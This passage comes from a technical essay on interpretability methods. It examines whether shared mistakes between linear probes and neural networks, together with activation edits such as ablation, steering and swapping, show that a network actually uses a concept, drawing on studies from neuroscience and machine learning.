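The visual cortex mostly followed the stimulus, and the other two areas mostly followed the choice. But when Goard and colleagues silenced the areas with light, they found that the mice needed all three while the stimulus was visible, and only the frontal motor cortex afterwards. The mice therefore needed the visual cortex even though its activity didn't change much when they made mistakes.

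*Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex LII/III* (Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer case of use without shared mistakes. Mice compared the vibrations of two neighbouring whiskers and licked on the side of the faster one. Each whisker has its own small region of cortex. Silencing one region shifted the mice's judgements against its whisker by the equivalent of a 13 or 26 Hz change in vibration, depending on the region, so the mice evidently used these representations.

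But the neurons represented the vibrations equally well whether the mice were right or wrong. The direction of activity for the stimulus was at right angles to the direction for the choice. Gardères and colleagues conclude that the mistakes probably arose in later areas. They recorded only some of the neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, so they could have missed a weak link.

Mistakes that arise elsewhere in the network are a serious problem for the claim that a common strategy requires similar mistakes. If the bird network represents the feet correctly and uses them, but its later layers confuse mallards with other ducks, a perfect feet probe shares none of the network's mistakes. Low agreement is evidence that the network doesn't use the concept only if its representation of the concept is wrong fairly often.

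The link between a representation and choices can also change with training. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* (Panniello, Gillon and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from eight mice as they learned to locate a pole with their whiskers. Information about the pole's position was present from the start, but information about the choice appeared mostly later. Among neurons with significant intersection information, this information rose to more than 75% of the stimulus information. Better performance alone can raise intersection information, so the researchers also compared samples of trials from each stage with performance fixed at 75% correct, and intersection information still increased. A similar analysis at several points in a network's training could show whether the network encodes a concept before its answers begin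 to depend on that concept.

### What carries over to artificial networks

The bird researcher can record every activation in a layer, while neuroscientists sample a few hundred neurons and can't rule out that others carry the relevant signal. If each layer takes input only from the one before it, no information can bypass the layer she records. Many networks have connections that skip layers, though, and she would have to record those too.

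Feedback is also less of a problem. In a network that processes a photograph in one pass, later layers can't influence earlier ones, so a probe can detect a decision only if it has begun to form by the layer being probed. But a language model that writes out its reasoning takes its own earlier words as input, so an answer it has written can affect all later activations. The probe should therefore use activations from before the answer.

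However, the main control in choice probability, repeating the same stimulus, doesn't work for the bird network. The same photograph produces the same activations and the same answer each time, so there is no variation to compare. The researcher has to use different photographs, which can differ in difficulty. She could add slight random noise to one photograph, but that noise enters before the first layer and can degrade both the feet and the bill at once.

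Sampling a language model's words at random doesn't solve the problem either. For a fixed prompt, the model computes the activations that the probe reads before it samples the first word, so the probe's output is the same every time and can't predict which word will be sampled.

Because the network repeats its answers exactly, a researcher who changes something inside it can compare its answer to each photograph before and after the change. Katz and colleagues had to compare different trials hours or days apart. The network's weights also stay fixed, so it can't learn to compensate over a few hundred trials, as Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys apparently did. But if the network represents the feet in more than one place, the representations she didn't change may still produce the same answer.

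## Studies that compared a probe's mistakes with the network's

Very few studies have compared a probe with its own network item by item. Lovering and Pavlick's work on invented drawings comes closest. Other studies report how accurate a probe is when the network fails, or compare probes across different networks.

### Combined probes for invented classes

Lovering and Pavlick used five image networks and drawings from 18 classes, with 1,000 training drawings per class. Three networks had already learned from large image collections, so the researchers trained only a linear classifier on their final activations. The other two learned only from the drawings. The networks named about 98% of new drawings correctly.

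The researchers first tried to remove a concept. For layout, they found the direction in the final activations that best separated the three layouts and deleted it. Probes then mostly failed to recognise the layout but could still recognise the shape and the edge. If the classifier relied on the same direction, it should have begun to confuse "dax" with "slup", which differ only in layout. But in all five networks, it still recognised the layout far more often than chance. Deleting more directions damaged all the concepts at once. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the classifier and the probes rely on different parts of the activations, but add that the deletion method may explain the result, since it removes only linear information.

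They then considered whether the networks use the concepts earlier, recognising layout, shape and edge in the first layers and merging them into a single representation of the class by the last. At each layer, they combined the three probes' outputs into a predicted class and compared it with the prediction of a classifier trained directly on the classes. The two predictions were about equally accurate in most networks, and the concepts became recognisable before the classes did.

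But the two predictions differed on individual drawings. Lovering and Pavlick measured this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the predictions are independent and 1 when one determines the other. The value stayed low until the last layer, except perhaps in one network. They call the result inconclusive, because two predictors guessing from the same poor representation will often disagree.

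A small calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose a layer represents everything about a drawing except whether its shapes are ovals or rectangles, and both readers guess independently between the two. Twelve of the 18 classes contain ovals or rectangles, so each reader is right on two thirds of the drawings, and the two readers disagree on a third. Their mutual information is still 0.84, because both always get the layout and the edge right and identify polygons correctly. The table compares this with readers whose mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes.

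| Two readers | Accuracy of each | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Guess only between ovals and rectangles | 67% | 0.84 |
| Recognise only the edge and guess the rest | 11% | 0.24 |
| Make unrelated mistakes | 50% | 0.08 |
| Make unrelated mistakes | 67% | 0.22 |
| Make unrelated mistakes | 98% | 0.90 |

Shared guessing therefore produces low mutual information only when the layer represents very little about the drawings, in which case the probe and the network would also misclassify most of them. If they classify most drawings correctly, unrelated mistakes better explain the low mutual information.

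Checking whether the wrong answers match would separate the two explanations more clearly. Two readers that guess only between ovals and rectangles always choose the same wrong class when both are wrong, while two readers with unrelated mistakes do so one time in 17. This test would still need a baseline, because some drawings tend to cause particular mistakes. In early layers, for example, the networks confused fuzzy ovals with polygons, as people do.

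The high value at the last layer isn't evidence that the network uses the concept either. As the table shows, two readers that are each right on 98% of the drawings reach 0.90 even if their mistakes are unrelated. In the earlier layers, the researchers trained both readers for the comparison, so neither prediction is the network's answer. Only the last layer's comparison includes that answer, and there mutual information mostly reflects the drawings that both predictions get right.

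### Grammatical number

Earlier, in 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues compared the LSTM language model with the probes for a subject's number. The probes were 90% accurate when the model was right and 62% accurate when it was wrong, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 5.5. The two sets of sentences were about equal in size, so kappa is about 0.28. Both values are approximate because the percentages are averages over the words of each sentence.

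The timing of the probe's mistakes is more informative. In one set of sentences, a noun of the opposite number came three words after the subject, and the verb came three words after that. When the model later preferred the wrong verb form, the probes were right less than half the time on the two words just before the verb. Number is either singular or plural, so the probes must usually have given the distracting noun's number, which the model's preferred verb form then matched. Every sentence compared had a distracting noun in the same position, so its presence can't explain why the model failed on only some of them.

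On the sentences the model got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the distractor appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the model often stores the number wrongly from the start. But a subject whose form doesn't show its number, such as "sheep", could cause the same early difference by making the sentence hard for any reader.

The researchers then used the probes to correct the model. After the model had processed the subject, they shifted its activations slightly so that the probes' output moved towards the correct grammatical number. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them. The first gain is only about three more correct answers, because there were just 41 ordinary sentences. The gain of 18 correct answers on the 369 nonsense versions is better evidence. The researchers had to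 supply the correct number, but the improvement still suggests that the model's later steps use something close to what the probes detect.

Another early study found much weaker agreement between a probe and its network. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a network restored missing word endings in Basque, and a probe predicted whether a word was grammatically connected to the nearest verb. The paper concludes that the network's activations largely contained the information needed to choose the right ending, even when the network chose the wrong one.

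### Illegal moves in chess models

Chess allows a stricter comparison, because a specific error in the model's representation of the board should lead to specific wrong moves. If a model represents a bishop on the wrong square, it may try to move the bishop from that square, which is illegal on the real board but legal on the board the model represents.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on lists of chess moves. A linear probe on the last layer predicted what stood on each square. Illegal moves were rare in ordinary games (the models with the most training data played legal moves at least 99.75% of the time), so the researchers had an opponent choose legal moves that made the probe's predicted board as wrong as possible. When the model played an illegal move, they checked whether it would have been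 legal on the predicted board.

| Training games | Illegal moves that were legal on the probe's board |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 26% to 58% |
| 2 million | 11% to 33% |
| 8 million or more | 2% to 19% |

One sentence in the paper describes these shares as moves that were illegal on both boards, but the table's caption and the paper's argument fit only the interpretation given here.

For the models trained on the most data, a wrong board explains few of the illegal moves, even though the opponent chose moves to make the board wrong. The shares for the smallest training sets are harder to interpret. A board with one or two wrong squares makes only a few extra moves legal, so 58% is probably far more than chance would produce. But the probe reads the last layer, which also determines the next move, so it may show a piece on an empty square because the model is about to move from that square.

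The opponent's results also suggest that the board decoded by the probe has little influence on the model's moves. In all 12 models trained on random games, an opponent that chose moves to mislead the probe caused illegal moves less often than one that chose moves at random. For the model trained in the standard way on 10 million random games, the rates were 54% and 67%. An opponent that aimed directly at causing illegal moves succeeded 97% of the time, so the model had many weaknesses to exploit.

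Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board decoded by the probe has only a limited causal connection with the models' moves, but their evidence concerns the last layer. A model could use a board representation in an earlier layer to choose its move and keep only a partly separate record of the board in the last layer.

### When the probe is right and the network is wrong

In the chess models with the most data, the board the probe decoded was often more accurate than the model's moves. Other studies have looked specifically for cases where the probe is right and the network is wrong. In the arithmetic experiment, the probe was right on most of the sums the network got wrong.

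*Attention Deficits in Language Models* used prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens (words or parts of words) in each stretch of filler, the language model Qwen2.5-3B was right on 20% of the prompts. When it chose a wrong word from the list of about 50 possible answers, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. With twice as much filler, the probe's accuracy fell to 39%. In a harder task, where the prompt gave one key three values in turn and asked for the first, the probe recovered 35% of the right answers with the shorter filler and 12% with the longer.

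The paper argues that the model fails to use available information whenever a probe's output carries more information about the right answer than the model's own output does. This is true, but the prompt itself contains the right answer, so the model leaves some information unused whenever it fails. It matters more whether the answer was in a form that the model could have used.

A probe on a middle layer recovered only 8% of the right answers, so the answer became decodable late in the network. The last layer's activations directly determine the score of every candidate word, and the right word may often have been a close second. A probe trained only on failures could have learned to discount the highest-scoring word. It would then be decoding the scores, which the pairing had already influenced, rather than a separate representation of the pairing.

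A probe might also succeed by detecting which words are in the prompt or which came last. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested for this in their task with eight nouns and eight action words by keeping the list fixed and asking about each noun. A probe that only detected the words or their order would give the same answer every time and be right on one question in eight. The probe did better than that in 15 of the 16 models, with accuracy as high as 98%. In those 15, it was therefore detecting which word belonged to the noun in the question, at least on average across trials.

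These failures count against the simplest form of reliance, in which the network's answer always follows the representation that the probe reads. But they don't show that the network never uses the concept. Suppose webbed feet add 2 points to a bird network's score for "mallard", and a grassy background adds 3 points to its score for "pheasant". The network may then answer "pheasant" for a mallard on grass, even though it represents the webbed feet correctly and uses them.

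The scores on failed items can help distinguish these cases. If the right word still scores much higher than candidates the prompt never paired with a key, the pairing probably influenced the scores but a stronger cue outweighed it. If the right word scores no higher than those candidates, the pairing had no visible effect on that item. The network may also make the mistake after it has used the concept.

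Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied a concept that should change a model's behaviour: whether an earlier step of a calculation contains an error. They gave five language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Linear probes distinguished these prompts from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. The probes also detected kinds of error that were missing from their training data, with AUROCs above 0.91.

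The same probes could not predict whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53 for identifying problems that a model solved with the original steps but failed with the planted error. The models therefore encoded the error about equally clearly whether or not it affected their answers.

The sample was small, however. Four of the models received 258 prompts each across three conditions. They solved only 23 to 31% of the original problems, so at most about 27 answers per condition could change from right to wrong. The fifth model, which reasoned at length before answering, solved 13%. Each AUROC for failure could easily be off by 0.1. The probes also made too few mistakes to test whether the models shared them.

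Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk also had the models recompute the step with the planted error. The probes then detected an error in only 32 to 39% of cases, down from 96 to 100%, but the final answers didn't improve. The researchers therefore claim only that the models encode the error, not that the encoding causes their answers.

### Probes in different models

Gorbett and colleagues compared many more mistakes, but across models rather than between a probe and its own model. They tested 15 language models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five collections of true and false claims. For each pair of models, they correlated the two probes' mistakes on false claims and did the same with the mistakes in the two models' outputs. They adjusted the outputs so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

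The average correlation was 0.28 for mass-mean probes and 0.25 for outputs, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.03 to 0.10). The correlation for logistic-regression probes was 0.12 higher than for outputs. Part of that gap came from training both probes on the same claims, because training them on separate halves of the claims lowered their correlation by about 0.04.

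Two mass-mean probes mistakenly labeled the same false claim as true for 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for two outputs. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their mistakes were no more independent than those of the outputs.

None of these correlations shows that a model uses its representation of truth. One model's activations have no effect on another's, so the shared mistakes must come from something the models or probes have in common, such as the claims, similar training texts or the labels. Differences in how difficult the claims are could alone produce correlations of this size. For example, if a fifth of the false claims are misleading, each model or probe might mislabel those as true 60% of the time and the other false claims 10% of the time. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, the correlation between the mistakes of any two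 is 0.25.

Gorbett and colleagues also suspect that popular misconceptions and misleading wording are hard for every model. This would help explain why choosing models from different families made little difference. With mass-mean probes, this choice lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

The same data could be used for a more direct test, comparing how strongly the mistakes of each model's probe correlate with that model's own outputs and with the outputs of the other 14 models. Difficult claims and common misconceptions would raise both correlations, so a clearly stronger correlation within the same model would point to a cause inside that model. Because the main probes read the last layer, that cause could still be the model's decision.

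### Concept bottleneck models as a positive control

Before relying on shared mistakes, a researcher should check that the method works on a network that certainly uses its concepts, such as a concept bottleneck model. The first part of this model converts the input into a list of probabilities, one for each concept, and the second part computes the answer from this list alone. In the check, these probabilities take the place of the probe's predictions.

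*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups such a model's mistakes by the concepts behind them. One model takes pictures of two handwritten digits from 0 to 3 and outputs their sum. In one group of mistakes, it read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6, the sum that the misreading implies. In a model that separates land birds from waterbirds, one group consisted of land birds that the model wrongly labelled "medium size" and classified as waterbirds. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds.

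Other groups contained no mistakes in the most important concepts. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, and the model often gave the wrong sum for the uncoloured pairs even though it identified both digits correctly. Its second part had been trained on too few examples of that combination. So a network that certainly uses its concepts can still make mistakes when its concept predictions are right.

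*CB-SLICE* analyses only wrong answers and deliberately groups those with similar concept mistakes, so it doesn't measure agreement. But we can calculate the expected agreement for an idealised model of this kind. Suppose it misreads each digit 5% of the time, independently, and always adds correctly. If we ignore the rare misreadings that cancel out, the sum is wrong on 9.75% of the items, and kappa between mistakes on the right-hand digit and mistakes on the sum is 0.66. If the model adds ten digits instead of two, kappa falls to 0.15, although the model still relies fully on every digit.

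Kappa falls because most of the wrong sums now come from other digits. In both cases it equals the highest value that the two accuracies allow, since every misreading of the right-hand digit makes the sum wrong. This remains true if the second part adds mistakes of its own, as it did with the uncoloured ones. For a concept that is one of many, researchers should therefore look at kappa as a share of its maximum. In an ordinary network, that share can be low even when the network uses the concept, because the probe is noisy or the network often gets the answer right despite getting the concept wrong.

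## Changing the concept inside the network and watching which mistakes follow

In a concept bottleneck model, a researcher can overwrite a concept's value and see whether the answer changes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes such a test on a standard collection of bird photographs. Raising the values of the concepts that people had labelled as present in each photograph increased accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. Although the model is built to answer from its concepts, this crude correction fixed only 61% of its mistakes and turned 10% of its right answers into wrong ones.

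An ordinary network has no list of concepts to overwrite, so the bird researcher has to edit the activations along the direction her probe reads. If the network uses the feet, introducing an error about them should lead to the same wrong species as a natural misreading does, and correcting a misreading should correct the answer.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

A linear probe outputs "webbed" when its score s = w·h + b is above zero. Moving the activations h along w changes this score and leaves everything at right angles to w as it was. To set the score to a chosen value t, the researcher replaces h with

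h + ((t − s) / |w|²) w,

where |w| is the length of w. Three common edits differ in the score they produce.

| Edit | Probe's score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ablation removes the part of h that lies along w | b for every photograph |
| Steering adds a fixed multiple of w | The original score plus a constant |
| Swapping copies the part along w from another photograph | The other photograph's score |

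Ablation also gives the concept a particular value, so it is not neutral. If b is −1, the probe labels every ablated photograph "not webbed", and the later layers may treat it the same way. Swapping is safer in this respect because the new value comes from a real photograph.

Researchers also use a form of activation patching that swaps all of a layer's activations between two inputs. This transfers everything the layer encodes, so it can show where in the network a step happens but not which concept matters.

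### Predicting the answers before the edit

From her table of shared mistakes, the researcher can predict what each edit should do if the network relies on the feet.

| Photographs | Edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Set the feet to the wrong value | A species with the wrong kind of feet |
| Both wrong | Set the feet to the true value | The right species |
| Only the network wrong | Set the feet to the true value | Still wrong, because the feet were already right |
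| Only the probe wrong | Set the feet to the true value | Still right |

Suppose the network misnames 100 mallards, and the probe misses the webbing on 40 of them. The researcher sets the network's feet score for all 100 to the average for clearly visible webbed feet. This change corrects 26 of the 40 shared mistakes, while random edits of the same size correct 2. The change to the feet score also corrects 3 of the other 60 mistakes. Misread feet probably caused about 24 of the network's 100 mistakes (the 26 corrected minus the 2 that random edits correct).

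Next, she changes the concept inside the network to "not webbed" for 200 mallards that the probe and the network both got right. The network changes 90 answers, 70 of them (78%) to species without webbed feet. In the mistakes the probe and the network shared before the edit, 30 of the network's 40 wrong answers (75%) were also species without webbed feet. The errors caused by the edit therefore resemble the natural ones, which is good evidence that the network uses the concept, as long as random edits don't produce the same pattern.

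The strength of the edit affects what the result shows. On the 60 photographs where the probe already outputs "webbed", a much stronger edit toward "webbed" could still change the network's answer from "pheasant" to "mallard" by outweighing whatever cue caused the mistake. That would show that the network can use the feet, but not that misreading them caused the mistake.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of this kind. They steered a language model's representation of Tokyo from "part of Japan" towards "part of France", then asked the model separately for Tokyo's country, region and continent. If the model's knowledge is organised as a hierarchy, its answers for region and continent should change to Western Europe and Europe, but they should stay the same if the steering is towards China instead.

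In Llama 3.1 8B, when all three answers should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When only the country should have changed, it changed in 42% of cases, and the region and continent each stayed the same in 85%. A simpler editing method preserved the region and continent slightly more often (87%), but it changed fewer of the answers that should have changed. An unchanged answer is therefore informative only if the same method can change other answers.

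The continent changed twice as often as the country, which is odd because the researchers edited only the link to the country. The direction for France may also encode "European", in which case the edit could change the continent directly.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a single repair. A language model evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) multiplied 7 by 14 in its second step instead of adding them. The researchers suppressed one internal feature that stood for multiplication, and the model then took the right step. One selected case can't show how often such repairs work. The earlier correction of grammatical number in an LSTM is better evidence, because it covered hundreds of sentences.

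### Comparison edits

Almost any large change to the activations will alter some answers, so researchers need to compare the intended edit with equally large edits in other directions. Sakata and colleagues found that edits along the concept directions succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions. *Prune to Probe* (2026) applies a stricter rule. It rejects any case where random edits move the output substantially, even if the intended edit moves it much more, because the network may be sensitive to any disturbance at that point.

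Edits along directions of equal length can differ in size. In a layer with 1,000 activations, the part of h along a random direction is typically about 3% of h's length (1/√1,000). If the part along the probe's direction is 20%, ablating it is an edit about six times as large. The researcher should therefore measure how far each edit moves the activations.

She should also edit directions for other concepts, such as twigs in the background, and a direction fitted to scrambled labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why the scrambled labels are useful. In that study, language models answered multiple-choice questions with a note attributing a particular wrong option to an expert, and the study tested whether the models' later explanations of their answers used a representation of the expert's choice.

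In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction for the expert's choice had a larger effect than erasing random directions. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect with edits of similar size, so most of the effect had little to do with what the expert chose. The effect was also only about 0.3% as large as that of changing the note itself. In a smaller model, swapping along the direction passed both comparisons, but its edits were about 3 and 12 times larger than the edits in those comparisons.

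When an edit has no effect, the researcher has to check that it could have had one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a check in which steering the model towards a different answer at the point where it answers changed none of 400 answers, so the researchers drew no conclusion from their steering results. When they instead swapped complete activations, the model's next mention switched to the intended candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the activations came from a random position in the same text.

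### Repairing answers with the probe's reading

Ravulapalli and colleagues tried to repair mistakes in eight language models that had to recall which action word a prompt had paired with a noun. Whenever the probe's word differed from the model's answer, they moved the activations from the average for the model's word towards the average for the probe's word, without using the right answer. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose from 32% to 75%, and the edit repaired 67% of the wrong answers, compared with 8% for random edits of equal size.

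These repairs relied on the probe already reading the right word. The edit strengthened that reading, which the model's answer had not matched, so it didn't correct a misread concept. The edit may also have inserted the answer directly, since the concept and the answer are the same word.

When the probe misread a pairing that the model had got right, the edit inserted the probe's wrong word into the network. Depending on the model, this turned between 3% and 36% of the right answers wrong. Random edits on the same trials did so for 4% to 29%, so much of the damage may come from the size of the edit rather than the wrong word. Counting how often the new answer was the probe's word would help distinguish these explanations.

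### When encoding and use come apart

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* tested small networks that continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a network has to know which open bracket came last, but not the depth, which is the number of brackets still open.

In four of the networks, a probe explained 71 to 89% of the variation in depth, yet ablating what the probe read did not lower the networks' accuracy. Blocking the second layer's attention to the last open bracket lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random connection.

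The result for a second concept, the distance between two brackets in the nesting, is harder to interpret. Removing 8 dimensions that the distance probe used lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing 8 random dimensions lowered it by 48.5. The activations had only 64 dimensions, so the random edit destroyed about an eighth of their content. The distance probe was also weak. Its predictions correlated with the true distances at only 0.35, so removing the dimensions it used may have left much of the distance information in place.

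Both probes read the final layer, after the network has looked up the matching bracket, so an ablation there comes too late to affect the lookup. When the researchers removed probe directions from the signals that control attention, attention to the right bracket, which had been nearly 1, fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The networks evidently don't need the information the probes read in the final layer, but the lookup may use some of the same directions.

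A network can also use only part of a probe's direction. Tiwari and colleagues studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged statements under instructions to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activations as sums of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "true" over "false" responded to each. Then they removed 16 features at a time.

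| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 13% |
| Features high only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random features | 1% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18% |

Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed fewer than half as many of the network's answers. The direction as a whole still clearly affects the answers, and removing even the probe-only features changed more of them than removing random features did. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", as we would expect if the removed features had supplied evidence for "true".

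Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a concept with no clear effect on the behaviour they tested. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, when they still hold the investment, than after a realised loss, when they have closed the account. In Gemma 3 4B, the average difference between the activations for the two kinds of prompt gave a direction that ordered 91% of new pairs correctly. Steering along this direction hardly changed how much the model bet. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, out of a maximum of 1,000, whether the researchers steered towards "realised" or "paper".

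In the unedited model, matched pairs of prompts that differed more along the direction did not differ more in bets (correlation 0.07). This agrees with the steering result, but the edit may have been too weak to change the concept. When the model had to classify scenarios as "realised" or "paper", it chose "realised" 14% of the time without steering and only 20% with strong steering. The researchers tested a single layer, so the model may also use the concept elsewhere.

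Sakata and colleagues found that models that encode a concept about equally well can respond very differently to edits. The table shows the share of items for which the researchers decoded the right parent category, followed by the share for which an edit made a new parent more likely than the original.

| Model | Locations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% / 63% | 90% / 65% | 69% / 14% |
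| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% / 65% | 75% / 53% | 53% / 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% / 55% | 81% / 35% | 62% / 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% / 55% | 80% / 12% | 58% / 12% |

For organisms, decoding was almost equally accurate in the two Qwen models, but edits succeeded about three times as often in the smaller one. The researchers tuned the method separately for each model, so settings chosen for another model can't explain the difference. The larger model may still use the relation in a form that these linear edits don't change, so their low success rate doesn't prove that the model ignores the relation.

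### Redundant copies

Networks can hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change nothing. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* describes four networks that learned to match a verb to its subject. In three of them, blocking a single connection in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also passed the subject's number through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

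The bird researcher can look for other copies of the original reading of the feet by training new probes on later layers after the edit. If the probes still recover that reading, she has to edit those copies too. Researchers could use the same check to follow up on Lovering and Pavlick's failed ablation.

Shared mistakes can reveal that a network uses a concept even when ablating one copy of it does not. Suppose grass hides the feet in an image, and the network copies its wrong reading of them to several places. A probe on any one copy will then share the network's mistakes, even though ablating that copy alone has no effect because the network can still use the others.

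### Edits outside the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that an edit can produce activations unlike any the network produces by itself. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural values fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first value from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the centre. All three common editing methods that Grant and colleagues tested moved activations away from their natural distribution.

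An edit to the network's activations can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a change v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. But an edit can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. The network's answer may then change exactly as predicted, but for a reason that doesn't apply in normal operation.

An edit can also break the network's computation. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a model's written reasoning had led to a wrong answer. Steering along the probe's direction improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Replacing half of each activation with its value from a correct attempt lowered one model's accuracy from 65% to 0%.

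Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal doesn't cause the mistakes. The model's collapse into incoherent text is weak support for this, because we can't tell from such text what the model normally uses. In a second model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, but judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 15 problems.

The bird researcher can reduce these risks by swapping in values from real photographs of similar birds. She can also start with small edits, check that the edited activations fall within the normal range, and confirm that the network still names ordinary birds correctly. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations when they trained an edit. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edit less accurate.

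### Removing too much or too little

If most birds with webbed feet in the training photographs are on water, ablating the probe's direction may also remove information about water. If the network represents webbed feet along several directions, ablating one leaves the rest. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both problems with validation probes trained separately from the probes that guide the edit.

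Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's output after the edit and the intended output. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the validation probes' outputs for other concepts, scaled so that the largest possible change gives 0. Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64.

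They tested edits to a subject's grammatical number in the language model BERT. The edits were supposed to leave the number of another noun near the verb unchanged. No method was reliable in every layer. Switching the subject's number between singular and plural was more reliable than removing it, and the more reliable methods changed the model's behaviour more. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method, although a rival method was more selective in one set of tests.

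An edit can have little effect even when the network uses the concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that correcting every concept raised a standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%, but a variant called ProbCBM improved only from 87.5% to 91.6%. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Those two vectors had become almost identical, so the correction barely changed the input to the final classifier. The bird researcher should therefore use a validation probe to confirm that her edit changed the network's representation of the feet before she interprets an unchanged answer.

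### Mappings that can fit almost any hypothesis

Some methods use the network's answers to learn where to edit. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks for directions in the network's activations where swapping values between inputs produces the answers a hypothesis predicts. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can align any such hypothesis with a network. A successful swap would then reflect the power of the mapping more than how the network works.

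The bird researcher avoids much of this problem if she takes the direction from a probe trained on labels and settles on it before she sees the effect of any edit. Eftekharizadeh applies the same rule to the choice of layer, because it would be circular to choose the layer where an edit works best and then report that it works there. If the bird researcher fits the edit to the network's answers, she should keep the mapping simple and test it on species she left out of the fitting. She should also repeat the procedure with scrambled labels and on an untrained network, where it ought to fail.

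Unedited mistakes offer another check. A mapping fitted to swapped pairs doesn't automatically predict which ordinary photographs the network will misname.

### What unedited mistakes add

An edit can show that a representation is able to change the network's answer, even when natural differences in the representation are too small to do so. In the earlier example, "mallard" usually led by 2 points, and misreading the feet lowered its score by only 0.5. An edit six times as large would lower the score by 3 points and change most answers. In that case, the weak agreement between the probe's natural mistakes and the network's is the better guide to how the network behaves on ordinary photographs.

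Ravulapalli and colleagues' repairs show the same gap. The information the probe read could determine the model's answer after the researchers strengthened it, but it had not determined the answer on those trials before the edit.

Shared mistakes on unedited photographs have the opposite weakness, because lost detail or a correlated concept, such as the bill, can cause them even if the network doesn't use the feet. Swapping only the feet score between two photographs leaves any blur in place. If validation probes show that the bill scores also stayed the same, neither blur nor the bill can explain a change in the network's answer. The researcher should make the swap at a layer where a probe can't yet read the species, or she may be editing the network's decision directly.

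Comparing the mistakes first makes sense because it needs only stored activations and answers, so the researcher can do it for many concepts and layers. From the joint mistakes, she can predict which wrong species a planted error should produce, write the predictions down, and then test them with edits on new photographs.

If the edits work but the natural mistakes rarely match, the network can use the feet but rarely makes mistakes because of them. If the mistakes match but the edits have no effect, she should check whether the network holds other copies of the concept or the edit was incomplete before concluding that something else caused the agreement.

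## A worked analysis of three simulated networks

Suppose the bird researcher tests three networks on the same 1,000 photographs. The networks and data are invented, and the counts exactly match the stated error rates, without the random variation of a real experiment. Because we made up the networks, we know which one uses webbed feet. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) similarly recommends trying real methods first on transformers compiled from a written program, because researchers already know how those transformers work.

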